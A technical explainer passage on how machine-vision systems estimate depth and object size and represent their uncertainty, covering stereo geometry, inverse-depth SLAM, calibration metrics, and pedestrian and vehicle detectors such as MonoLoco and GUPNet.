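# How machine vision represents uncertainty in depth and size estimates

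## What an image leaves open about distance and size

Machine vision uses software to take measurements from camera images. Two of the most useful measurements are depth, which is the distance from the camera to the surface that appears at a given pixel, and the physical size of an object. A car's software uses depth to brake in time, and a doctor using an endoscope needs to know a growth's size to decide what to do about it. An image contains neither measurement directly, because each pixel records the light arriving from one direction but not how far that light has travelled.

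Software fills this gap in two main ways. Some systems triangulate from two or more views. Others, called monocular, use one camera and usually one image, and rely on patterns learned from training data. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the monocular kind, up to today's foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then used on many kinds of scenes without retraining. The survey distinguishes metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which gives the shape of a scene but not its scale. Doubling every value in a valid set of relative depths gives an equally valid set. A relative depth map can therefore place a chair correctly in front of a table without showing whether the room is full-sized or part of a doll's house.

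### One camera: size against distance

The usual model of a camera is a pinhole. Light passes in straight lines through a single point and lands on a flat sensor behind it, and similar triangles give

h = f × H / Z

where H is the real height of an object, Z its depth, h its height in the image, and f the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the sensor. With f in pixels, h comes out in pixels too.

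With a focal length f of 1000 pixels, a car 1.44 m high and 18 m away appears 80 pixels high. A 1:18 scale model of the same car, 8 cm high and 1 m away, also appears 80 pixels high. The image determines only the ratio of height to distance, H/Z, which is 0.08 in both cases. Size and distance are therefore uncertain together, and if one is estimated from the other, a 10% error in the first produces a 10% error in the second. When a system assumes a standard height for pedestrians, the variation in their actual heights leads to a proportional uncertainty in their distances.

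Focal length is also part of this ambiguity. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) expresses the whole ambiguity as one rule. If the focal length is multiplied by α, the real height by β and the depth by αβ, the image height stays the same. The model car is the case where α = 1. When β = 1, the rule describes a zoom lens, which makes a distant object look like the same object close up.

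Digital zoom can test whether software can tell magnification from closeness. Cropping a photograph and enlarging the crop has the same geometric effect as using a longer lens. Nothing in the scene moves, so the estimated depth of each point still in view should not change. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (Noor and Arifin, 2026) applied this test to 800 images. On one street scene, Depth Anything V2, a widely used model that works from pixels alone, estimated the median depth of a set of points as 28.5 m in the original photograph and 7.8 m after a threefold zoom. A laser scanner measured the same points at 21.3 m. Across all the images, the model's depth estimates shrank almost in proportion to the zoom, as they would if the camera had moved closer.

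Models that estimate focal length as well as depth did better, but under a threefold zoom their focal-length estimates grew by a factor of only 1.63 to 2.05. Noor and Arifin attribute this to training. An estimator trained to minimise squared error does best by returning an average of the focal lengths that could have produced the picture, weighted by how common each was in the training set. If a camera's focal length is unusual, that average is too close to the common focal lengths. When they gave one of these models, Depth Pro, the true focal length, its depth estimates barely changed under zoom. A picture of a flat wall seen face-on contains no clue to the focal length, so no estimator could pass the test on it without outside information about the camera.

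Even when the camera is known, a nearby model car can produce the same image as a distant real one. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) states that many three-dimensional shapes project to the same image, and that only prior knowledge makes some of them more plausible than others. Here, that knowledge is mostly of the familiar sizes of things. Defocus blur can help a little because it depends on real distance, so *DfD-GS* (2026) adds it as a physical cue. Most models, though, depend on what they learned in training.

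In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 recent metric depth models on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half its pixels had an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the reference measurement. The best model configuration failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong. To illustrate the difficulty, they give the example of a bare wall, which can look the same photographed from 1 m or 5 m away.

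One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of objects on scale error. In the HAMMER dataset, a robot arm filmed the same tables twice along the same path, with and without objects on them. Adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models, and the average failure rate fell from 49% to 30%. Detail alone is not enough, however. In a second dataset, almost all the models underestimated depth by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 where printed posters covered the surfaces. Those were separate recordings, so the link to the posters is only a correlation, but it is plausible because a poster can be any size.

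### Two cameras: error that grows with the square of distance

A second camera removes the need to guess at sizes. Hold up a finger and close one eye, then the other: the finger jumps against the background, and it jumps further the nearer it is. In a stereo pair, two cameras a known distance B apart (the baseline) view the same scene, and the horizontal shift of a point between their images is its disparity, d. For aligned cameras

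Z = fB / d

so large disparities mean near points and small ones mean far points.

The weak step is matching. Software has to find the same point in both images, and it does so only to within some fraction of a pixel. Write σ_d for the standard deviation of that error, its typical size. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) treats it as constant for an ordinary stereo system, at about 0.1 pixel for the hardware it measured. The effect on depth is not constant. Differentiating Z = fB/d gives

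σ_Z ≈ Z² σ_d / (fB)

so doubling the distance quadruples the expected depth error.

With f = 1000 pixels, B = 0.5 m and a cautious σ_d of half a pixel, the formula gives a depth uncertainty of 0.1 m at a distance of 10 m and 2.5 m at 50 m. The last column below shows the depths calculated directly, without the formula, for a disparity one pixel too large and one pixel too small.

| True depth | Disparity | σ_Z from the formula | Depth if disparity is off by one pixel either way |
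|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 50 pixels | 0.1 m | 9.8 to 10.2 m |
| 50 m | 10 pixels | 2.5 m | 45.5 to 55.6 m |
| 100 m | 5 pixels | 10 m | 83.3 to 125 m |
| 250 m | 2 pixels | 62.5 m | 167 to 500 m |

At 50 m, a disparity error of one pixel can make the depth estimate 4.5 m too near or 5.6 m too far, depending on the error's direction. At 250 m, the same error makes the estimate 83 m too near or 250 m too far. A two-pixel error at that distance could reduce the disparity to zero, which corresponds to a point infinitely far away.

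With a short baseline, depth estimates become unreliable at much shorter distances. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When 3DGS Meets Narrow Baselines*, study clips from a camera that hardly moves, where successive frames serve as the views from two cameras. With 5 mm between viewpoints, a focal length of 1300 pixels and a matching error of 0.2 pixel, they calculate a depth uncertainty of 3% at 1 m and 31% at 10 m. If the camera moves only 1 mm, the matching error at 10 m exceeds the disparity itself.

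The formula covers random error only. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a stereo-camera company, distinguishes precision, the agreement between repeated measurements, from accuracy, their closeness to the truth. It argues that precision is usually what matters in stereo because a one-off adjustment can remove any constant offset, but it sets aside whether the adjustment lasts. If one camera in the example later slips out of alignment by a single pixel, the stereo pair will place a car at 45.5 m instead of 50 m every time. Repeated readings will still agree closely, so a σ based on their agreement will be small despite the 4.5 m error.

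Comparing cameras with laser scanners requires distinguishing depth from range. Depth is the distance to a point measured along the direction the camera faces, and range is the straight-line distance from the camera to the point. For a point 30 degrees off to one side at a depth of 10 m, the range is about 11.5 m.

### Storing one over the distance

The lopsided ranges caused problems for early mapping systems. In simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM, software uses images from a moving camera to map the surroundings while working out the camera's position in that map. The standard tool was the Kalman filter, which updates estimates as new measurements arrive and represents every uncertainty as a Gaussian, the symmetrical bell curve. Civera, Davison and Martínez Montiel (2008), in *Inverse Depth Parametrization for Monocular SLAM*, describe a very different distribution for depth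 after a small camera movement. The probability rises sharply from a definite minimum distance to a peak, then tails off very slowly towards infinity. A point that has not visibly shifted might be 10, 100 or 1000 units away.

A system can store the inverse depth, ρ = 1/Z, in place of Z. Since disparity is d = fB/Z = fBρ, a symmetrical error in disparity gives a symmetrical error in ρ. In the stereo example, the standard deviation of ρ is 0.001 per metre at every distance. A point at 50 m has ρ = 0.020, and two standard deviations either way give 0.018 and 0.022, which correspond to depths of 55.6 m and 45.5 m. A bell curve therefore fits the error in ρ, and converting to metres produces the skew in depth.

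Inverse depth also makes infinity an ordinary number, ρ = 0. Civera and colleagues started each new point with an inverse depth of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% region runs from just under one unit of distance out to infinity and on into negative values of ρ. Those negative values have no physical meaning, but including them lets a single Gaussian cover points that may be infinitely far away. A Gaussian on depth itself can include zero distance but can never reach infinity. In their outdoor test, the region for a point on a nearby car included infinity for about 250 frames, until the camera had moved far enough to rule it out. The region for a point on a distant tree still included infinity at the end of the test.

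Inverse depth took more memory, with six numbers per point instead of three, so their system switched to ordinary coordinates once a point's depth was well established. *RT-SLAM* (2012), which describes one such mapping system, called the approach "now widely accepted", and *VINGS-Mono* (2025) still computes its per-pixel uncertainty in inverse depth.

### What a system can output

A mapping filter stores its uncertainty internally. Designers decide separately what to pass on to the driver, the robot controller or the surgeon, and they have more options than a number with or without an error bar.

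| Form of output | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Point estimate: one value, nothing else | A parking display that reads 1.2 m |
| Value with σ | A bathroom scale that reads 70 kg, with a typical error of 0.5 kg printed in the manual |
| Interval | A delivery slot between two and four o'clock |
| Full predictive distribution | A forecast with a 60% chance of no rain, 30% of a little and 10% of a lot |
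| Several samples | A hurricane map with twenty possible tracks, one for each run of the weather model |
| Several surfaces | A shop window: glass at 2 m and a mannequin at 3 m, both visible at the same spot |
| Refusal to answer | A blood-pressure monitor that shows an error code when the arm moves |

A detailed representation of uncertainty can be reduced to a simpler one, but the lost detail can't be recovered from the result. Suppose a system gives even odds that a photograph shows a real car at 18 m or a scale model at 1 m. Its distribution is multimodal, meaning it has more than one peak, whereas a unimodal distribution has only one. The mean is 9.5 m, a distance at which there is no car under either interpretation. Reporting the standard deviation of 8.5 m as well signals a problem, but anyone who assumes a bell curve will still take 9.5 m as the most likely distance.

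Two peaks in a depth distribution represent two alternatives, only one of which is correct, as in the car photograph. At the shop window, both depths are correct because two surfaces are visible in the same place. Even a perfect distribution over a single depth would misrepresent the window, because it assumes that only one depth is correct.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing from the input, so reducing it requires another view or another sensor. More training will not enable a network to determine how far away a featureless wall is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. A network trained only on streets may do badly in a warehouse, and training it on pictures of warehouses would fix this.

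Many systems combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into one total. *UfM* (2026), a paper on depth networks for small robots, treats each pixel's depth as a Gaussian whose variance can combine aleatoric terms, epistemic terms and the disagreement between successive views. If the aleatoric and epistemic errors are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m give a total of 0.5 m, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16.

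In practice, the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what counts as the input, since a second camera removes much of the uncertainty that was aleatoric with only one. It can also be hard to tell which kind is present. Nearly every model failed on many of HAMMER's empty-table pictures, and *What the Averages Hide* leaves open whether those images contain enough information to recover the scale.

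A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to run several networks and measure how much they disagree. In the same tests, on images where at least 6 of the 11 models failed, an average of 92% of the failing models erred in the same direction. These models were published independently rather than built as an ensemble, but the result suggests that networks in an ensemble could also agree and still be wrong.

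### Judging a stated uncertainty

A stated σ can be right or wrong, and four terms help describe how. Ranking describes whether points with larger stated uncertainty have larger errors, whatever the size of either. Calibration describes whether the stated uncertainties match the size of the errors that occur. (Camera calibration is different and means measuring a camera's focal length and alignment.) Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, and comparing it with the intended share checks calibration directly. For a Gaussian, an interval of two σ either side of the mean should contain about 95% of true values. Sharpness describes how narrow the stated intervals are.

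Suppose four systems make the same errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m at four points and differ only in the σ they attach to their estimates. The error ratio is the typical size of error divided by σ, so a system with a ratio of 1 is calibrated and one with a ratio above 1 is overconfident. Four points make the arithmetic easy to follow but are far too few to establish calibration in practice.

| System | Stated σ at the four points | Ranking | Error ratio | True values within 2σ |
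|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 m | Perfect | 10 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 0.46 m at every point | None | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 m | Perfect | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| D | 5 m at every point | None | 0.09 | 4 of 4 |

System A would work well for discarding the worst pixels but would be dangerous for setting a safety margin. Multiplying all its uncertainty values by ten fixes this and yields system C. Rescaling does not fix B, which is calibrated on average, because its values do not distinguish good points from bad ones. D has full coverage but is useless because it is hardly sharper than no answer at all. Good coverage alone therefore proves little, so formal calibration scores need to be reported with a measure of sharpness.

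Real systems can greatly understate their depth uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tested the software that had reconstructed their phone clips by checking its depth estimates and stated uncertainties against laser measurements at 11,142 points. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the estimates contained 25.9% of the laser depths overall and 11.2% in the worst of the four scenes. Some of the mismatch may come from the laser reference, particularly at the edges of objects, where a small misalignment gives the depth of the wrong surface, but this seems unlikely to account for such a large gap. The points typically fitted the images to within a quarter of a pixel, so a close fit in the image did not guarantee an accurate depth.

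How much the uncertainty in a distance or size estimate matters depends on the action that relies on it. In the earlier example, a stereo pair measured a car at 50 m. A vehicle that needs 30 m to stop can act on that figure and ignore the uncertainty. If it needs 48 m, there is about a one in five chance that the car ahead is already too close, which the single figure doesn't show. An aircraft on approach, a robot arm beside a worker and a doctor measuring a polyp have different margins and sources of error, but each case raises the question of when a single number would mislead whoever acts on it.

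## A pedestrian of unknown height

A car with one camera can estimate a pedestrian's distance by assuming the pedestrian is of average height. The typical size of the resulting error can be calculated from statistics on human height. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2019) did this in *MonoLoco*, then trained a small neural network to output a distance with a confidence interval, so they could compare the network's uncertainty with the error they had already calculated.

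### The task error

Under the pinhole relation, a pedestrian of height h at distance d looks exactly as tall as a person of average height h_mean at some other distance d′, where

d′ / h_mean = d / h

Software that assumes the average height will output d′ = d × h_mean / h. Its error, which Bertoni and colleagues call the task error, is

e = |d − d′| = d × |1 − h_mean / h|

Their height data come from a study of 63,000 European adults. Men averaged 178 cm and women 165 cm, each with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. If half the pedestrians are men, the overall mean is 171.5 cm. An estimate that assumes this height for everyone would place a man of average height who is 20 m away at 19.3 m, and a woman of average height at 20.8 m. Averaged over the whole adult population, the error is about 4.6% of the distance, or 0.9 m at 20 m. The follow-up paper, *Perceiving Humans* (Bertoni, Kreiss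 and Alahi, 2020), gives this error as approximately 1 m.

The error from assuming a pedestrian's height grows in proportion to distance, whereas stereo error grows with distance squared. At 50 m, the height-based error averages 2.3 m, close to the 2.5 m uncertainty of the stereo pair in the previous section. At longer distances, assuming a height can be more accurate than using stereo.

### A child in the road

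The average doesn't show how large the error can be in the worst cases. Suppose a child 1.2 m tall stands 20 m from a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels. The child appears 60 pixels high, as would a 1.715 m adult at 28.6 m. Software that assumes the adult height will place the child 8.6 m too far away. A vehicle that needs 25 m to stop would then appear to have enough room when it is already too close.

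Short people always come out too far away and tall people too near. The errors are also unequal, because h is in the denominator. At 20 m, someone 20 cm shorter than average comes out 2.6 m too far away, and someone 20 cm taller comes out 2.1 m too near.

An error bar based on adult heights would not include the child's true distance. The standard deviation of adult height, with men and women combined, is about 5.6% of the mean. For an estimate of 28.6 m, this gives σ = 1.6 m, and the child's true distance is more than five σ from the estimate. A distribution that included children would have some probability near 20 m and some near 28.6 m, and could have two peaks. Bertoni and colleagues include teenagers in their analysis, but only down to age 14, when boys have reached about 90% of their full height and girls about 95%.

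### What MonoLoco outputs

MonoLoco works in two stages. An existing pose detector finds a person's joints in the image, including the shoulders, hips and ankles. A network with about 400,000 parameters then converts the joint positions into a distance μ and a spread b. These two numbers define a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and thicker tails. The training loss for a person at true distance x is

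L = |1 − μ/x| / b + log(2b)

The first term contains the error as a fraction of the true distance, so b is a fraction too. An output of 20 m with b = 0.05 means 20 m give or take 1 m. Using fractions makes an error of 1 m count ten times as much at 5 m as at 50 m, which suits a car. It also penalises an estimate of double the true distance twice as much as an estimate of half, so training slightly favours underestimates.

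Training provides no target value for b. Suppose the network's distance estimates are typically off by 10% for a certain kind of pose. The loss is −0.30 with b = 0.05, −0.61 with b = 0.10, and −0.42 with b = 0.20. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a spread equal to its typical error.

Bertoni and colleagues tested MonoLoco on KITTI, a standard collection of driving images with measured positions for cars and pedestrians. The table gives average errors in metres for pedestrians whom every method detected. KITTI's three difficulty levels depend on how large and how visible a person is in the image.

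| Method | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shoulder-to-hip length | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| MonoLoco, trained on KITTI | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| MonoLoco, trained on nuScenes, another driving dataset | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 3DOP, a stereo method | 0.63 | 1.18 | 1.94 |
| Task error | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The first row comes from a simple formula that assumes every torso is 50.5 cm long. Its error on easy pedestrians is more than twice the task error, so height variation cannot be the main cause. Joints are hard to locate to within a pixel or two when a person is only a few dozen pixels high, and the same pixel error has a larger effect when the measured segment is short, like the torso. MonoLoco uses all the joints and does better, though its error on hard cases is still about twice the task error. Its predicted spread exceeds the task error, and the gap grows with distance,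 which Bertoni and colleagues attribute to noise in the joint positions.

The stated intervals were about the right width overall. For a Laplace distribution, 63% of true values should fall within one spread of the estimate, and on KITTI 68% did. Adding epistemic uncertainty, estimated by running the network 50 times with random parts switched off, raised coverage to 84%. If that wider interval represents one standard deviation either way, a Laplace distribution would put about 76% of true values inside it, so the combined intervals were somewhat too wide. Their width also depended on the share of the network switched off, which was chosen by hand. Raising that share from 5% to 40% increased coverage from 82.8% to 88.3%.

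For safety, the direction in which an interval misses the true distance matters more than its overall coverage. Of 1,932 detected pedestrians, 48% were nearer than MonoLoco's estimate, and the interval contained the true distance for 89% of those. The remaining 11%, roughly 100 people, were nearer than the near end of their interval. The results do not separate pedestrians by height, so they don't show whether children made up a large share of the 100.

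MonoLoco predicts range instead of depth, which adds an error unrelated to the person's height. With a flat sensor, a person's height in the image depends on depth, but MonoLoco justifies using range by arguing that people at equal range look equally tall anywhere in the picture. For someone 30 degrees off to one side, range exceeds depth by 15%, three times the average task error. The network cannot easily correct for this because the software first centres each pose, which discards the person's position in the image.

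### Is the task error a limit?

The task error is the expected error of a method that assumes everyone is the same height. Any clue to a person's actual height can reduce this error, although both papers describe it as a bound that no monocular method can beat. If software could tell men from women and used the average height for each, the expected error at 20 m would fall from 0.9 m to about 0.65 m. Clothing and body proportions could distinguish many children from adults.

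Another cue avoids height altogether. On flat ground, a level camera at height H_cam sees the point where a person's feet touch the road at a distance below the horizon that depends only on depth:

Z = f × H_cam / (v − v₀)

Here v is the image row of the feet, counted downwards, and v₀ is the row of the horizon. With the camera 1.5 m above the road, the feet of the child at 20 m are 75 pixels below the horizon, so the formula gives 1000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 m. The calculation does not use the child's height. An error of one pixel in locating the feet changes the answer by less than 0.3 m.

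The formula has the same form as the one for a stereo pair, with the camera's height in place of the baseline, and its error also grows with the square of distance. If the child stands on a kerb 15 cm high, the feet appear 67.5 pixels below the horizon and the estimate becomes 22.2 m. If braking tips the camera by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the horizon moves by almost 9 pixels and the estimate can be off by more than 2 m in either direction. Parked cars also often hide people's feet. Bertoni and colleagues avoided relying on the ground because methods that do so need a fixed, calibrated camera and fail when people are on stairs.

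The two cues tend to fail separately, because a kerb affects the estimate based on the road but not the one based on the person's height, and an unusual height does the reverse. A large disagreement between them is a warning that at least one is wrong. For the child, one cue gives 28.6 m and the other 20 m, and a system that computed both could at least brake for the nearer distance.

### From the height of a car to its distance

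Software that draws three-dimensional boxes around vehicles often uses the same geometry:

depth = f × h / h_2D

where h is the vehicle's real height and h_2D is the height in pixels of a flat rectangle drawn around it in the image. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, built a detector called GUPNet on this relation. They show examples in which an error of 0.1 m in the real height moves the depth by as much as 4 m, and they call the effect error amplification.

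An error in estimated height causes the same percentage error in depth. If a network misjudges the height of a 1.5 m car by 0.1 m, or 6.7%, its depth estimate for that car at 60 m will be off by 4 m, which is also 6.7%. In metres, the error is multiplied by the ratio of distance to height, which is 40 here. A network can therefore estimate heights very well and still produce depths that are useless for distant cars.

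GUPNet addresses this by estimating a distribution over the real height h, with a mean and a standard deviation σ. Multiplying both by f/h_2D gives the mean and standard deviation of the depth. For example, with f = 1000 pixels, a rectangle 50 pixels high and an estimated height of 1.5 m with σ = 0.045 m, the depth is 30 m with σ = 0.9 m. The network then adds a learned correction to the depth, which has its own σ, and adds the two variances to get the total uncertainty.

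This calculation treats the rectangle's height as exact. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *GUPNet++*, gave it an uncertainty as well, using the standard rule for multiplying and dividing uncertain quantities:

(σ_depth / depth)² = (σ_h / h)² + (σ_2D / h_2D)²

In the example, σ_h is 3% of the height. If the rectangle is also uncertain by 2 pixels, or 4%, the total is 5%, and σ for the depth rises from 0.9 m to 1.5 m. The rule is an approximation for small percentages. A car 150 m away makes a rectangle only 10 pixels high, so a 2-pixel error gives a depth of 125 m or 188 m. As with stereo, the distribution has a long tail on the far side, which σ alone does not show.

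Deriving the uncertainty in depth from the uncertainty in height improved detection. KITTI's car benchmark counts a predicted box as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total volume the two boxes cover. It computes average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and gives its correct boxes higher scores than its wrong ones. On easy cars, Lu and colleagues obtained 19.69% when a network estimated depth and σ directly. Using the height formula for depth while still estimating σ directly lowered this to 18.23%, and deriving σ from the height distribution as well raised it to 20.86%.

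### A score that is not a probability

GUPNet converts its σ, in metres, into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by calculating exp(−σ). A σ of 0.1 m gives 0.90 and a σ of 1 m gives 0.37. The score is not the probability of a defined event, so 0.37 does not mean a 37% chance that the estimated depth is within a specified distance of the true depth.

The score exp(−σ) depends on the unit of length, so it cannot be a real probability. If σ is 1 m, the score is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The same σ in feet is 3.28, which gives a score of about 0.04.

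Average precision does not reveal this fault because it depends only on the order of the final scores. Squaring every score would not change it. A good benchmark result therefore supports GUPNet's ranking of its detections but not its calibration. Lu and colleagues also show a few images in which σ is high for hidden or distant cars, but these too are evidence only about ranking.

GUPNet++ replaced the score with one that does refer to an event. The software first calculates Δ, the furthest it could move a box in depth while keeping a 70% overlap with the original. The score is then the probability, under a Laplace distribution, that the true depth is within Δ of the estimate:

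score = 1 − exp(−√2 × Δ / σ)

Both Δ and σ are lengths, so the units cancel. The table gives the two scores for objects facing directly towards or away from the camera, all with σ = 1 m.

| Object | Length | Δ | GUPNet score | GUPNet++ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6 m | 0.11 m | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Car | 4 m | 0.71 m | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Bus | 12 m | 2.12 m | 0.37 | 0.95 |

The new score raised average precision on easy cars from 23.56% to 24.76%. The score is a calibrated probability only if σ is the right size, the errors follow a Laplace distribution and the rest of the box is accurate. Average precision does not measure whether those conditions hold. The benchmark defines success as a 70% overlap, but software in a car approaching a pedestrian would have to use the depth distribution itself to calculate the probability that the person is nearer than the car's stopping distance.

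### An error bar around the wrong point

Detectors have improved since GUPNet and MonoLoco came out several years ago. On KITTI's test images, average precision for moderately difficult cars rose from 14.20% with GUPNet to 16.48% with GUPNet++ and 20.55% with MonoPCA. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which introduced MonoPCA, also finds that the height formula gets the depth wrong even when the focal length, real height and rectangle height are exact, and that the error is larger for larger objects.

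The reason is that vehicles have thickness. Nearer things look bigger, so the top and bottom of the rectangle around a car normally come from its nearest corner. The formula therefore gives the depth of that corner, while detection benchmarks ask for the depth of the car's centre. The gap between them is

Δ = (L/2) × |sin γ| + (W/2) × |cos γ|

where L and W are the vehicle's length and width (Δ here is unrelated to the tolerance in GUPNet++). The angle γ is 90° for a vehicle seen end-on and 0° for one seen from the side. For a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, the gap is 2 m end-on and 0.9 m side-on. For a 12 m bus seen from behind, it is 6 m.

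The σ from the height distribution does not include this gap. As the height estimate improves, σ shrinks towards zero around a point still 2 m from the car's centre. A σ learned from depth errors may widen to cover the gap, but a symmetrical interval cannot show that the errors all have the same sign. GUPNet's learned correction can shift the estimate and remove much of the bias. On KITTI's validation images, Zhang and colleagues obtained 24.73% with the plain formula, 25.73% with a learned correction and 26.22% by adding Δ directly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the last difference could partly be chance.

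Whether the front-surface depth counts as an error depends on its use. For braking, the distance to the back of the car ahead is more useful than the distance to its centre. Problems arise when one part of a system outputs one distance and another part is designed for the other. If the planning software treats a centre depth of 20 m as the distance to the bumper, it will overestimate the gap by 2 m.

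Adding Δ also introduces new sources of error, because depth now depends on the estimated length and angle. Mistaking a side-on car for an end-on one would shift the example car's estimated depth by 1.1 m. On Waymo, another driving dataset, MonoPCA's average precision exceeded that of the previous best method by 4.77 percentage points within 30 m, 1.61 points between 30 and 50 m, and 0.2 points beyond 50 m. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to Δ staying the same size at every distance while other depth errors grow.

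The derivation also requires the camera to be no higher than the vehicle's roof. If the camera is higher, the far end of the car sets the top of the rectangle instead of the near end. For a camera 2.5 m up, as on a truck, looking at the end of a car 1.5 m high and 20 m away, the corrected formula gives about 18 m. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they have not studied substantially different camera setups.

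### Moving the camera up or down

A detector that performs well at the camera height used in training can fail when only that height changes. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the detector GUPNet on simulated images from a camera at car height, then tested it with the camera 0.70 m lower, as on a small delivery robot, and 0.76 m higher, as on a truck. The table gives average precision at 70% overlap. CHARM3R is their modified version of GUPNet, and the last row shows GUPNet after training at each test height.

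| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Original height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| CHARM3R | 19.5% | 55.7% | 27.3% |
| GUPNet trained at each height | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |

Depth errors were the largest single cause of the collapse. Substituting the true depths raised GUPNet's results to 34.8% with the low camera and 39.0% with the high one. On average, GUPNet placed objects 0.53 m too far away when the camera was low and 0.63 m too near when it was high. For a 4 m car seen end-on, a shift of only 0.71 m is enough to fail the overlap test.

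Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern to how networks use an object's position in the image. Objects on the road appear lower in the image when the camera is higher, so a network that has learned to associate low positions with nearness will underestimate their depth. The errors are in the same direction for every object, so they do not average out. The data used to learn σ at one camera height contain no examples of this error.

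CHARM3R also estimates depth from the point where the object meets the ground, using the camera's actual height, and averages the two estimates. A detector that used only the ground estimate had the opposite errors, 0.80 m too near with the low camera and 0.55 m too far with the high one. Averaging within the network brought the mean error below 0.1 m.

The paper presents a proof that ground-based estimates must err in this direction, but the proof omits a term that is not small. In the exact formula, the change in camera height and the change in the object's image position cancel, leaving no error. The errors in the experiment more likely arose because the network misplaced the contact point. If so, the cancellation of errors that CHARM3R relies on is specific to these networks. It may not occur in other networks or on real roads, since all the tests used simulated images.

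Kumar and colleagues also let the network learn how to weight each estimate. At the original height, this scored slightly better than a plain average, 56.5% against 55.7%, but with the high camera it scored only 9.5% against 27.3%. The training images had all come from one height, where the ground estimate was the weaker of the two, and the learned weights could not adapt when the camera moved.

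## Adding error bars to a general-purpose depth model

MonoLoco estimates distances only for people, and GUPNet only for the kinds of object in its training data. A foundation model such as Depth Anything V2 estimates the depth of every pixel in almost any photograph, but its output includes no σ. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) compares five ways of adding one.

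Depth Anything V2 has an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of numerical features, and a depth head, which turns those features into a depth map. Its developers trained it on computer-generated images, which come with exact depths, and on real photographs labelled by a larger model. This training produces good relative depth. To obtain depths in metres, Landgraf and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on each of four datasets, using three model sizes from 25 million to 335 million parameters.

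| Dataset | Scenes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | Rooms | 795 | 654 |
| Cityscapes | City streets | 2,975 | 500 |
| UseGeo | Ground seen from the air | 551 | 277 |
| HOPE | Household objects | 49,450, all synthetic | 457, all real |

### Learning σ from errors

One of the cheapest methods gives the depth head a second output. For each pixel, the network now produces a depth μ and an uncertainty σ. If the true depth is y, the training loss is

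L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or Gaussian loss. Apart from a constant, it is the negative logarithm of the probability density at y under a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Minimising it makes the true depths as probable as possible under the distributions the network predicts.

As with MonoLoco, the training data contain no correct value for σ. Suppose the network's depths are typically off by 0.1 m on a nearby object and by 1 m at the far end of a corridor. The table gives the loss for several values of σ.

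| σ | Loss with an error of 0.1 m | Loss with an error of 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | −1.80 | 47.70 |
| 0.3 m | −1.15 | 4.35 |
| 1 m | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 3 m | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The loss is lowest with σ = 0.1 m on the table and σ = 1 m in the corridor. In general, the best σ for a group of pixels that the network cannot distinguish is the group's root-mean-square error. The network cannot measure its error on a new image, so it has to recognise the kinds of places where its errors were large in training.

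The loss penalizes overconfidence far more than vagueness. In the corridor, it rises by 47 when σ is ten times too small, but by only 1.8 when σ is ten times too large.

Nix and Weigend proposed this loss in 1994, and Kendall and Gal (2017) introduced it to computer vision in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They pointed out that pixels with a large σ have less influence on training, so wrong labels do less damage. This can also hold back learning, because doubling σ cuts an error's influence on μ to a quarter. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) credits Seitzer and colleagues with showing that networks can lower the loss by inflating σ instead of improving their estimates. Its own remedy is to train the estimates first and introduce the Gaussian loss afterwards.

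### Disagreement between depth maps

Three of the other methods produce several depth maps of the same image. At each pixel, the average of the maps is the depth estimate and their spread is the uncertainty. If three maps put a chair at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 m, the estimate is 2.13 m with σ = 0.15 m.

Dropout sampling, which MonoLoco also used, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Developers normally switch parts off only during training, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part. Landgraf and colleagues continued to do so after training and ran the network ten times per image.

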